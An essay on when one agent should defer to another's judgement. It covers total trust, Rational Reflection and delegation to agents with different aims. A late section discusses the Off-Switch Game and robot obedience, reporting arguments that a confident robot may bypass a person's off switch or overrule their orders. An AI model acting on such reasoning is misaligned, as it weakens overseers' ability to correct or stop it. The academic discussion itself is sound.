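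Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, start from decisions instead. Their idea is that Alice defers to Bob if she would rather give him power of attorney than choose for herself. She doesn't get to see what he believes or picks before handing over the decision. They show that this is equivalent to a condition on her estimates, which they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

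E_Alice(X | E_Bob(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

When she learns that Bob expects X to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t. She doesn't have to match his exact figure, as she would under expectation endorsement.

The theorem applies when there are finitely many possible states and Alice and Bob have the same payoffs. Under these conditions, Alice totally trusts Bob if and only if, for every decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting him choose as by choosing for herself.

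To see why Alice needs total trust, suppose it fails because Bob's test is right 70% of the time but he thinks it is right 90% of the time. After a positive result, he expects drug L to be worth 90, but Alice, on learning this, expects only 70. She would then not want him to choose between L and a sure payoff between those two figures, such as the safe drug at 80. Bob would give L after a positive result and the safe drug after a negative one. The two results are equally likely, so leaving the choice to him is worth (70 + 80) / 2 = 75 to her, less than the 80 she would get from the safe drug. Whenever total trust fails for some quantity, she would not want to leave Bob a choice between that quantity and a sure payoff just below the threshold.

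The proof that total trust is enough is by contradiction. Suppose Alice totally trusts Bob but expects some fixed option to do better than letting him decide. Let S be the payoff of whichever option Bob would pick.

1. Alice expects the option minus S to be positive. So there must be some state, among those she thinks possible, where Bob expects this too. If he were sure to expect zero or less, total trust would make her expect zero or less.
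2. Search all the states she thinks possible and all the options for the largest gain that Bob ever expects from an option over S. Call the option O and the gain M.
3. In that state O must be Bob's own favourite, since any option he preferred would have shown a larger gain. The same goes for every other state where he expects to gain M from O.
4. In all of those states he would therefore pick O anyway, so the actual gain from O over S is zero.
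5. On learning that Bob expects a gain of at least M, Alice should expect a gain of zero. M is positive, so she doesn't totally trust him after all.

Dorst and colleagues handle ties between options separately, in an appendix. If Bob is certain of his own credences, he can't expect to gain by overriding his own choice, and the contradiction comes at the first step. The later steps are for agents who are unsure what they themselves would pick.

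*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to decisions about whether to delegate to AI systems, and gives a small example. There are two states, a and b, which Alice thinks are equally likely. Bob's credences in a and b are 0.8 and 0.2 in state a, and 0.1 and 0.9 in state b. One bet pays 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the other does the reverse.

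| | In state a | In state b |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected payoff from the bet on a | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Bob's expected payoff from the bet on b | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bob's choice | Bet on a | Bet on b |
| Actual payoff | 1 | 1 |

Alice expects 0 from either bet if she chooses for herself and 1 if Bob chooses. With only two states, we can check total trust directly. If a quantity is higher in a than in b, Bob's estimate of it is also higher in a. When Alice learns that his estimate is the higher one, she knows that the state is a and that the true value is at least his estimate. Her own 50–50 estimate is never below his lower one. The same holds for quantities that are higher in b.

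Bob is modest here, because in state a he gives a probability of 0.2 to state b, where he would have other credences. Alice can therefore prefer to let him decide and yet not want to copy his choice once she sees it. For example, suppose another option pays 1.2 in state a and −2 in state b. In state a, Bob expects 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.56 from it, so he still prefers the bet on a, from which he expects 0.6. In state b he wouldn't choose it either. Alice still expects 1 from letting him decide and no more than 0 from deciding alone. But if she sees him pick the bet on a, she knows that the state is a, and she would rather have the 1.2. So she totally trusts him but doesn't control-endorse his choice. The converse can't happen with a single decision, because if Alice would copy each choice that Bob might make, then on average she can't lose by leaving the decision to him.

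Total trust has to cover quantities because decisions depend on how much is at stake. Dorst and colleagues found an example in which Alice trusts Bob about the probability of every proposition, including conditional probabilities, but still shouldn't let him decide whether to take a bet. Alice's credences in the three possible states are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. Bob's are (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) in the first state, (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) in the second and (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) in the third. The bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in the three states. Bob expects to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6 depending on the state, so he is certain to accept, but Alice expects the bet to lose 0.26.

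### Trust and accuracy

A more natural reason to follow Bob is that his beliefs are more accurate than Alice's. Dorst and colleagues show that Alice totally trusts Bob about a quantity exactly when she expects his estimate of it to be at least as accurate as hers under every proper scoring rule.

Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a direct proof for all quantities at once, using Jason Konek's measure of accuracy. Given its credences, an agent would accept every bet on which it expects not to lose and refuse the rest. On this measure, the agent's inaccuracy is the total of its losses on the bets it would accept and the gains it would miss on those it would refuse, weighted by how much each bet matters.

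When Alice compares her inaccuracy with Bob's, only the bets on which they disagree matter. If she totally trusts him and learns that he accepts a bet she would refuse, she no longer expects to lose by taking it. If she learns that he refuses a bet she would accept, she no longer expects to gain by taking it. So she expects his choices to be at least as good as hers where they differ. If total trust fails for one bet, it also fails for a region of similar bets, and under a score that gives those bets enough weight, she will expect Bob to be less accurate than she is.

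Expecting Bob to beat her on one particular accuracy score doesn't show that Alice should let him make a particular decision. The following example simplifies one from Dorst and colleagues. Alice's credence in rain is 0.2. If it is going to rain, Bob is certain that it will, and if it isn't, his credence in rain is 0.4. The Brier score penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, so Alice expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for herself and 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 for Bob. But suppose Bob decides for her whether to buy a bet that costs 0.35 and pays 1 if it rains. His credence is at least 0.4 either way, so he is bound to buy it, and Alice expects to lose 0.15.

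Trust on one subject also doesn't extend to others. Most people trust a weather forecaster about the weather but not about much else. Total trust about a single question covers only the quantities that its answer settles, and it can hold even when Alice wouldn't adopt the forecaster's probabilities. Dorst and colleagues give a case with four equally likely states. It rains in two of them, where the forecaster's credence in rain is 1 and 0.6, and stays dry in the other two, where it is 0.6 and 0. Alice's own credence becomes 0.5 if she learns that the forecaster's is exactly 0.6, but 2/3 if she learns only that it is at least 0.6.

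Suppose a bet costs 55 and pays 100 if it rains. If the forecaster decides, Alice wins 45 in two states, loses 55 in one and doesn't bet in the last, for an average gain of 8.75. On her own she would refuse the bet and get nothing. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post, makes the general point that someone who doesn't match the forecaster's probabilities can still prefer the forecaster's decision, whatever the payoffs. The forecaster in this example isn't modest, so self-doubt doesn't explain the difference between trusting and matching.

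### When aims differ

The theorem about total trust assumes that Alice and Bob have the same payoffs. The most serious objection to this position is that their payoffs will often differ. This threatens absolute endorsement, and with it any reason for Alice to act as Bob does, but it doesn't affect control endorsement, since she can still accept that L is the best bet by Bob's aims.

Herrmann and colleagues prove a theorem about how much agreement she needs. They assume that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and aims, so the theorem doesn't apply to their two-state example. They also assume a wide range of possible acts, including any act that does one thing if some event happens and another thing if it doesn't. Let Bob's type be a full description of his beliefs and aims, let u be Alice's utility function and let v be his. Then Alice can hand him every decision without expecting to lose if,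 and only if, for every type he might be and any acts a and b,

if E_Alice(u(a) | Bob's type) > E_Alice(u(b) | Bob's type), then E_Bob(v(a)) > E_Bob(v(b))

In other words, once she learned exactly what Bob believes and wants, he would have to share any strict preference she then had. It also follows that if he thinks one event is more probable than another, she must then think the first at least as probable as the second.

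The proof constructs a decision from a single disagreement between Alice and Bob. Suppose that, given that Bob is of a certain type, Alice would prefer a and Bob would choose b. Take two acts that are equivalent to a and b respectively if Bob is of that type, and that have the same result as each other if he isn't. Bob will pick the act equivalent to b, and Alice will do worse than if she had chosen for herself.

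This is a demanding condition, partly because it doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Suppose the manufacturer of drug L gives Bob a bonus worth 3 to him each time he uses it. After a positive test, L is worth 90 to Alice and 93 to Bob. If another drug is worth 92 for certain, he will give L and she will be worse off by 2. By the theorem, she then can't hand him every decision, just as she couldn't if he were trying to harm the patient. But the bonus can never make her worse off by more than 3 per decision, because he will pass over a better drug only when it is better by less than 3. If Bob instead didn't care about side effects, there would be no such limit. Alice could also learn from a biased choice without copying it. If she knows about the bonus, she can infer from his choice of L that the test was positive, and use the better drug herself.

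Much less agreement is needed if Bob will only face decisions of a certain kind. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, he only decides whether to buy, at a given price, a bet that pays 1 if it rains. Alice's credence in rain is 0.5, and Bob's is either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks he is very underconfident, because she is certain that it will rain if his credence is 0.6 and that it won't if his credence is 0.4. He always buys below a price of 0.4 and never buys above 0.6, as she would. Between those prices, she expects him to buy only when it is going to rain. She can therefore leave all such bets to him. Yet if the price were 0.9 and she learned that his credence was 0.6, she would want to buy and he wouldn't.

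In that example, Bob shares Alice's aims and is only underconfident. In two other examples, their aims differ. In both, a box holds an amount of money that Alice will receive if someone opens it, and all possible amounts are equally likely. Before deciding whether to open the box, Bob learns one amount that is not in it.

In the first of these, the amounts are −5, 3 and 8. Alice would open the box and expect 2. If Bob shared her aims, deferring to him would raise this to about 2.33 because he has extra information. But he values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, which lowers her expected payoff from deferring to about 1.92. The 0.42 she loses from his different aims exceeds the 0.33 she gains from his information, so she should decide for herself, by a small margin.

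In the second case, the amounts are −400, 25, 100 and 225 dollars. Opening the box has an expected payoff of −$12.50, so Alice alone would leave it shut and get nothing. Bob values money by its square root, counting a loss of $400 as −20 and a gain of $225 as 15, so he opens the box in one situation where Alice, with his information, would leave it shut. Leaving the decision to him still brings her about $22.90 on average, compared with about $29.20 if he shared her aims, according to the paper's state-by-state table. Herrmann and colleagues also add a $50 fee that she pays him, and conclude that she should still delegate. That can't be right if she cares only about money, because the fee is more than he earns her. Even if he charged it only when he opened the box, she would lose about $2 on average.

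Bob may also be able to do things that Alice can't, which Herrmann and colleagues call his reach. In their example, he has exactly her beliefs and aims, but he may come across any of five boxes, and she only three. Her three are worth about 0.67 on average if she opens only those worth opening, and his five are worth 1.9. She could pay him up to about 1.23 and still gain by delegating. In principle, she could even gain by delegating to someone who wanted her to do badly, if the worst of that agent's options were better for her than the best of her own. Differences in reach can also make her lose by delegating, even to an agent that shares her aims and that she totally trusts, because it may face worse problems than she would have.

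## Accepting only claims about what is rational

Alice can learn from Bob's choice without leaving the decision to him. If she accepts that he chose rationally, she can work out what he must have learned to choose as he did, and then decide for herself. As before, she predicts his choice from what he believes and wants, whether or not his beliefs are true. That choice is also evidence about the patient. How far it should change her mind depends on what else she knows, and he may have known none of that when he chose.

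### Starting from different credences

Suppose Bob starts with a credence of 0.5 that the patient has the gene. Alice starts at 0.05, because she has read a survey in which one patient in twenty had it. Bob runs the test that is right 90% of the time. Alice doesn't see the result, but she learns that he has given drug L.

From her model, she knows that Bob gives L only if his credence is above 0.8, and that only a positive result would take it that high. So she is certain that the test was positive, that his credence is now 0.9 and that L is rational for him. To judge whether L is best, she combines the positive result with her own starting credence:

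P_Alice(gene | Bob gives L) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

L is therefore worth 32 to her and R 68, while the safe drug is worth 80, so she would give the safe drug. She doesn't control-endorse Bob, since she wouldn't copy him, but she finds no fault with his reasoning.

A positive result is nine times as likely with the gene as without it, so it multiplies anyone's odds by nine. Bob's odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and Alice's go from 1:19 to 9:19. She would copy him only if her starting credence were above about 0.31.

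Bob's choice still changes what she does. Before she heard about his choice, R was worth 95 to her and she would have given R. The table uses her own credences to compare three policies that she could adopt before learning which drug he gives.

| Alice's policy | Expected value to her |
|---|---|
| Ignore Bob and give R | 95 |
| Copy whatever Bob gives | 90 |
| Give the safe drug if Bob gives L, and R if he gives R | 96.7 |

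Copying is worth 90 because the test is right nine times in ten, whether or not the patient has the gene. For the last row, she expects Bob to give L 14% of the time, in which case she uses the safe drug, which is worth 80. She expects him to give R the other 86% of the time, which raises her credence that the gene is absent to 99.4%. So by her own estimate, she does best by using his choice as evidence, and copying him is worse than ignoring him.

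She can learn about the quality of his evidence in the same way. Suppose she doesn't know whether he had the good test or one that is right only 70% of the time. With the weaker test, he would give the safe drug whatever the result. If he gives L, she knows he had the good test and it was positive. If he gives the safe drug, she knows he had the weaker test, but learns nothing about the gene. She can draw these conclusions because he chooses rationally, even if his choice turns out badly.

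Whether Alice should keep her 0.05 depends on where it came from. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) says that you treat an adviser as a guru when you defer completely to their judgement, believing what they would believe if they also had your extra evidence. Alice can treat Bob as a guru and still refuse to copy him. If he had read the survey and accepted it as she did, he too would have reached 0.32 and given the safe drug. But if there were no survey and she just found the gene less plausible than he did, treating him as a guru would mean adopting his 0.9. If she counts him as a peer instead, Elga holds that she should give his conclusion the same weight as her own. A plain average of 0.32 and 0.9 is 0.61, and at that credence the safe drug is still the right choice.

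### When it is unclear what is rational

Alice could be certain that L was rational for Bob because she knew his starting credence and how accurate his test was. Evidence is usually harder to assess. If Bob judges from a patient's history and his own clinical experience, neither he nor Alice may know exactly what credence that evidence supports. And if Alice has all the same evidence, a claim about what it is rational for Bob to believe presumably applies to her too, so it would be odd for her to accept the claim and leave her credence in the gene unchanged.

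Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, examines a principle that makes this connection exact. Let Cr be an agent's credences and Pr the credences that would be most rational for someone in the agent's situation. Then for any proposition A and any number n,

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

If the agent supposes that the rational credence in rain is 0.9, the agent's own credence in rain, on that supposition, should be 0.9.

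The principle leaves room for some self-doubt. In one of Christensen's examples, Ava is 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat, but she doubts that 70% is exactly what her evidence supports. If she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, she can remain 70% confident. Brayden, a staunch Republican, is also 70% confident, but he learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of things he dreads, so he should lower his credence.

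Christensen also describes a pilot who works out that there is enough fuel to reach a more distant airstrip, then sees that the altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At that height, lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their noticing. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but Christensen thinks the pilot would be grossly irrational to rely on the calculation, even if the altimeter is faulty and the pilot's reasoning was perfect.

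The trouble arises in a case that Christensen adapts from Timothy Williamson. Chloe is looking at an unmarked clock with only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. Her credence is 0.3 that the hand is at minute 21, 0.2 each for minutes 20 and 22, and 0.1 each for 19 and 23. Suppose these credences are rational, and that she has a reliable chart of which credences would be rational for her at each position of the hand. The pattern is always much the same, peaking at the hand's actual position. So the rational credence in minute 21 is 0.3 only if the hand is at 21. If Chloe supposes that the rational credence is 0.3, she should therefore be certain that the hand is at 21. But by Rational Reflection, her credence on that supposition should be 0.3.

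Christensen considers giving up the principle, denying that Chloe's credences were rational to begin with, and allowing that they are rational only for someone who hasn't seen the chart. McCutcheon (2018) defends the principle against the example in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*. McCutcheon argues that, on the received view, ideal agents make random errors but never systematic ones, and that the critics who use the clock ignore this. There is something odd about Chloe's position, because if the pattern simply moves with the hand, she expects the rational credence in minute 21 to be just under 0.2 on average, although her own is 0.3.

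Dorst's *Evidence* gives a simpler example, in which exactly one of two people, Alice and Imani, has the credences that their shared evidence supports. Imani is certain that she is the one. Alice thinks they are equally likely to be the one. If Alice supposes that the rational credence in "Imani is the one" is 0.5, she should conclude that the rational credences are her own, because Imani's credence is 1. On that supposition, Alice's credence that Imani is the one should therefore be 0, but Rational Reflection requires it to be 0.5.

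Alice is modest in this example, since she isn't certain that her own opinions are the rational ones. Dorst proves that the problem is general. Anyone who satisfies Rational Reflection must be certain that the rational credences leave no doubt about which credences are rational.

This problem would not arise if rational people were never modest, but Dorst argues from disagreement that they sometimes are. Suppose you are fairly confident that one of two spoons is longer, and a colleague with the same evidence is not. If you were certain that your confidence was what the evidence supported, you would conclude that your colleague had misjudged it, and you would have no reason to change your mind. But most people think you should become less confident, which is reasonable only if you weren't certain that you had judged the evidence correctly.

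### New Rational Reflection and the anti-expert

Elga proposed a repair in 2013, which he called New Rational Reflection. Let ρ be some complete set of credences that might be the rational one. Then

Cr(A | the rational credences are ρ) = ρ(A | the rational credences are ρ)

When Alice supposes that ρ is the rational set of credences, she has information that someone with those credences may lack. So she should update ρ on the fact that it is the rational set before adopting it. This gives the right answer about Imani, because if Alice's own credences are the rational ones, updating them on that fact lowers her credence in "Imani is the one" from 0.5 to 0. It also gives the right answer about the clock, because Chloe would be certain that the hand is at 21 if she learned that her credences were the rational ones.

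The repaired principle, New Rational Reflection, is too weak, however. In Dorst's example, Sybil and Phan have looked at the spoons and know that one of them has judged the evidence correctly, but each is 90% confident that it was the other. They satisfy the principle because they would agree about everything once they knew which of them it was. Yet whichever of them has the rational credences is 90% confident, wrongly, that the other has them, and both can work this out in advance.

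Suppose Sybil and Phan can take a bet that wins $1 if Phan got it right and loses $1 if not, take the same bet on Sybil, or decline to bet. The option that maximises expected utility by the rational credences is always the losing bet. They can know beforehand that it will lose and that declining would cost nothing. They would also be more accurate if they gave each possibility a credence of 0.5.

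A person's opinions can have this structure even if evidence never does, and Dorst and colleagues make the same point with an expert whose credence in the true possibility is always 0.2. Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world and Bob always gives 80% credence to the wrong one. If Alice learned his exact credences, she would know which state was actual, and so would Bob if he learned that those were his credences. Under New Rational Reflection, that would be enough for Alice to count as deferring to him, though she would lose every even-money bet between the two states that she let him make for her. Dorst and colleagues accept that New Rational Reflection is necessary for deference but deny that it is sufficient.

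### Trusting without matching

Dorst's solution is to drop the exact figure. If Alice learns that the rational credence in something is exactly 0.5, she learns that it isn't higher, and that can count against it, as it did with Imani. If she learns that the rational credence is at least 0.5, she rules out only lower credences. Provided that rational credences tend to be higher in truths than in falsehoods, this can't count against it. So Dorst proposes that for any proposition A and any threshold t,

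P(A | the rational credence in A ≥ t) ≥ t

where P is itself the rational credence function. He calls this Simple Trust. The full principle, Trust, requires the same after any new information. Imani causes no trouble, since if the rational credence that she is the one is at least 0.7, she must be the one, and Alice's credence goes to 1. Sybil and Phan fail the test. On learning that the rational credence in Phan's being right is at least 0.9, they should conclude that Sybil is right, which takes their credence in Phan to 0.

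Trust allows considerable self-doubt. If it is rational to be at least 90% confident that one should be at least 90% confident of a claim, Trust requires a credence of only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in that claim. For Bob, that is just enough to make L a better choice than the safe drug. He could also be 90% sure of the gene, and so give L, while thinking it 50% likely that his evidence supports a credence of 80% or less. He couldn't think this more than 50% likely without lowering his credence in the gene.

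Trust implies that whenever people should be certain of something, they should also be certain that they should be. Dorst acknowledges that this is a drawback. Many philosophers reject the implication because it seems that someone could know a thing for certain and still be unsure of having enough evidence for it. Dorst thinks Trust is worth accepting anyway, since weaker principles allow cases like Sybil and Phan's.

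He also conjectured that Trust is equivalent to a condition about decisions, namely that people always expect to do at least as well by following informed evidence as by choosing an option in advance. He and his colleagues later found that the conjecture was false, with the bet paying 29, −3 or −13 as a counterexample. They extended Trust from propositions to all quantities, which gives total trust.

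Dorst and colleagues also work out how an expert can be modest and still deserve total trust. Each set of credences the expert might have must be an average of two things: what someone with those credences would think on learning that they were the expert's, and the other credences the expert might have. An expert who meets this condition can differ only very slightly from one who fails it. Suppose one of three doctors has read a scan correctly, and the expert is whichever of them did. The table gives the expert's credences about which doctor that was.

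| Who read it correctly | Credence in doctor 1 | Credence in doctor 2 | Credence in doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Doctor 2 | 5/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 |
| Doctor 3 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

Alice can totally trust this expert, for instance if she thinks each doctor equally likely to be right. But if 1/16 in the middle row moves from doctor 3 to doctor 1, the row becomes 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16, and nobody can totally trust the expert. Suppose a bet wins 5 if doctor 1 was right, loses 1 if doctor 2 was and loses 10 if doctor 3 was. Doctors 1 and 3 would refuse it. Doctor 2 now expects to gain 6/16 × 5 − 8/16 × 1 − 2/16 × 10 = 0.125 and would accept. So the expert takes the bet only if doctor 2 was right, in which case it loses 1. With the original credences, doctor 2 would have expected to lose about 0.81 and refused.

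### What a forecast of 75% is worth

As the earlier bet on rain showed, Alice can trust a forecaster on one subject without matching the forecasts, even if the forecaster has no self-doubt. If she can see the forecasts, she can also correct them. Suppose she knows the 120-day record of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
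| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 |
| 25% | 70 | 21 |
| 0% | 14 | 0 |

It rained on 48 of the 120 days, so Alice's credence in rain starts at 40%. If she learns only that the forecast is at least 75%, her credence becomes 27/36, or exactly 75%. If she learns only that it is at most 25%, her credence becomes 21/84, or 25%. So she trusts the forecaster about rain. But if she learns that the forecast is exactly 75%, her credence becomes only 70%, because the forecaster is slightly overconfident on those days.

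Each day, Alice is offered a bet that costs 72 and pays 100 if it rains. Without a forecast, she would always refuse it and gain nothing. If the forecaster decided for her, the forecaster would buy it on the 36 days with a forecast of at least 75%. Alice would collect 2,700 and pay 2,592, a gain of 108. If she saw each forecast and decided for herself, she would buy only on the six days when the forecast was 100%, and would gain 168.

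This example supports accepting only claims about what is rational better than the drug example does, because the forecaster really is better informed. If Alice couldn't see the forecasts, she would do well to hand over these decisions. But she does even better by seeing the forecasts and correcting for what she knows about the forecaster.

### A machine in Alice's place

Two models from 2016 and 2017 put a robot in Alice's place and a person in Bob's. In the first, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering some act on a person's behalf. It can go ahead at once, bypassing the person. It can propose the act and wait, in which case the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off. The act has some value U to the person, and being off has value 0. The robot's goal is whatever is good for the person,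 but it is uncertain about U. If π(U) is the probability that the person lets an act of value U go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the robot's expected payoff if it waits, and the second is its expected payoff from the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

A rational person in this game allows the act when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot then never loses by waiting, and that it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, suppose the robot thinks the act has a 60% chance of being worth 20 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, because the person will stop the act if it is harmful.

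The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they make the wrong decision 30% of the time, waiting is worth 6, which is still more than the 4 from going ahead without them. If they are wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot should go ahead. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, and the act looks good on balance, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that was 95% sure the act was good should wait only if it thought the person was wrong less than 5% of the time.

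Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a more realistic kind of error, in which the person is more likely to slip when little is at stake. They again find that the robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain about U, and less when the person is noisier. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for a person who might make a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recasts the game so that nature first draws the value of the act, describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

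The robot should not always defer to a rational person. In the game, the person knows what the act is worth, so the rational decision is also the best one, and a robot that accepts either kind of claim accepts both. Suppose instead that the person is perfectly rational but relies on a test that is right 90% of the time. They will make the wrong decision one time in ten, and for the robot this is the same as dealing with an informed person who makes a mistake one time in ten. If the robot is already 95% sure that the act is good, it should go ahead, even though stopping it may be rational for the person. Alice was in much the same position when she learned that Bob had given L.

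Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that the person may also know things the robot doesn't. Even a robot that knew exactly what the person wanted might choose something disastrous because it lacked one of those facts. That is a reason for keeping an off switch, but it gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone only if the robot allows that it might be missing such a fact.

The second model is about when a robot should obey orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that carries out each order literally. Suppose a man asks a robot for tea on two mornings and coffee on the third. The robot starts with no idea which drink he prefers, and assumes that he wants the same drink every day but asks for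 the wrong one a fifth of the time. The three orders make it 80% likely that he prefers tea, so the robot should bring him tea on the third morning too.

That conclusion is only as good as the assumptions behind it. If he likes coffee after a bad night, and the robot has no way to represent how he slept, it will overrule a correct order. The robot can also misjudge how often he makes mistakes. If it is 85% sure that he wants tea and he asks for coffee, it should bring tea if he asks for the wrong drink one time in five, but coffee if he does so one time in ten. Milli and colleagues analyse both kinds of error, a wrong model of what the person cares about and a wrong estimate of how rational they are. They also study how a robot might begin to detect that its model is wrong. They suggest that robots should decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience.

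In both models, the robot has the person's good as its goal from the start. Herrmann and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2025 work on delegation.

### If Alice's model of Bob is wrong

Someone who favours accepting best-action claims can use the tea example against Alice. Her figure of 0.32 depends on her survey, her estimate of how accurate Bob's test is, and her account of how he chooses. If any of these is wrong, she may mistakenly overrule a better-informed doctor. Suppose the survey covered the wrong population, and half of patients like this one have the gene. Then L is worth 90, Bob was right to give it, and Alice loses 10 by giving the safe drug.

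She can include some of this doubt in her calculation. If the survey is right, copying Bob gets her 32 instead of 80, a loss of 48. If she wrongly overrules him, she loses 10. She should therefore copy him if, before hearing of his choice, she thinks it more than about 57% likely that the survey doesn't apply and that the true figure is one half. Otherwise she should give the safe drug. She doesn't have to accept that L is best in either case.

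This works only for mistakes she has thought of. The robot in the tea example couldn't allow for the man's bad nights, because its model had no way to represent them. If Bob sees something in the patient that Alice has no concept of, she can't assign it a probability, and she may do better by generally leaning towards his choice than by following her best calculation. That is the strongest argument for going back to best-action claims, and it applies most clearly when Bob has far more experience than she does.

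But to lean towards Bob's choice, Alice also needs a model of him. She has to believe that he has good information, reasons well and wants what she wants, and she can be wrong about any of these. Her model needs less detail, which leaves fewer places for error but also gives her less to help predict when he will fail. Over many patients, Bob's choices between L and R would be right nine times in ten whether the gene was common or rare, so she couldn't tell from his overall record that he was using the wrong starting credence.

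Alice can do better by checking how often L cures the patients Bob gives it to. It will cure about a third of them if one in twenty of all patients has the gene, and nine in ten if half of all patients have it. After a few dozen such cases, she would know whether to trust her survey. But if Bob kept giving L to patients it didn't help, the results wouldn't show whether he was misjudging his evidence or wanted something other than a cure.

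## Predicting conduct without accepting either claim

Alice may not need to judge Bob's choices. Suppose she runs the hospital pharmacy. Drug L takes an hour to prepare, so she would like to start before his order arrives. Starting early gains her 10 if he orders L and loses her 20 if he doesn't, so she should start if she thinks it more than two-thirds likely that he will. It makes no difference to her whether L is the best drug for the patient, or whether it is rational for Bob to give it.

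The calculation has the same form for anyone whose plans depend on what Bob does:

EU(a) = Σ_b P(Bob does b) × V(a, b)

V(a, b) is what Alice can expect from doing a when Bob does b, and the sum covers everything he might do. As long as her choice doesn't affect his, she only needs to know one thing about him, how likely he is to take each action.

Alice can even leave open how Bob decides. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) proves that playing against a probability distribution over an opponent's strategies has the same expected payoff as playing against the average of those strategies. Suppose Alice thinks it 60% likely that Bob always orders L after a positive test, and 40% likely that he does so half the time. On average he orders L 80% of the time, so starting early is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Calculating its value under each theory and then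 averaging gives the same result, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.

On this view, a learned model should be judged only by its predictions, and calling Bob rational adds nothing to it. If he is rational, his record will already reflect that, and if he isn't, assuming that he is will make the forecasts worse. The tired Bob, for example, confuses L with R one time in five. A forecaster who assumed that he always chose rationally would be certain of L after a positive test and would have an average Brier penalty of 0.2. One who just counted his past orders would forecast L at 80% and have an average penalty of 0.16.

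Alice can also use counting to learn what Bob's choice reveals about the patient, by checking how often L cures the patients he gives it to.

### The exchange of 1982

Game theorists argued about a version of this view in the journal *Management Science*. Game theory traditionally looks for solutions, combinations of choices that fit with everyone being rational. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, proposed that players use ordinary Bayesian decision theory instead. Each player assigns probabilities to what the others will do, as one might for the weather, and then picks the best response. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they pointed out that rational players could do this without reaching a Nash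 equilibrium.

In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, John Harsanyi objected that Kadane and Larkey were throwing away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He wanted game theory to establish "how to choose these subjective probabilities in a rational manner" (quoted in Larrouy and Lecouteux 2017, *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*).

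Harsanyi's point is easiest to see when one option is worse than another whatever anyone else does. Alice can be confident that a rational Bob won't take the worse option, even if she has never watched him choose. But often she can predict little from his rationality alone. Larrouy and Lecouteux discuss the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. Each gets 3 if both hunt the stag, and 1 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting the hare gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

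Let p be Alice's probability that Bob will hunt the stag. Hunting the stag is worth 3p to her and hunting hares is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so she should hunt the stag if p is above one half. Bob's position is the same. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both hunt the stag and another in which both hunt hares. Alice can know that Bob is rational, and that he expects her to be, and still have no idea what p should be. If she had seen him hunt hares with eight of his last ten partners, she would have some basis for estimating p.

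Robert Aumann later tried to tighten Harsanyi's restriction by assuming that all the players start from the same probabilities, and that everyone believes that everyone is rational, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Larrouy and Lecouteux think these assumptions demand too much of real players. They also object that theorists who work this way derive the players' beliefs from the choices those beliefs were supposed to explain. A player who hasn't chosen yet would get no advice from such a theory. They quote Michael Bacharach and Susan Hurley, who call the players' starting probabilities "the central unknowns of the theory".

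Kadane and Larkey acknowledged that they had left this question open. They wanted economists to study where the probabilities come from, and suggested looking to cognitive psychology. Harsanyi allowed that players may not expect complete rationality from each other, and claimed only that game theory could then help them heuristically to form reasonable expectations. After these concessions, they disagree mostly about how much weight to give the assumption of rationality. Alice can count Bob's rationality as evidence about what he will do, but she has no reason to let it override his record.

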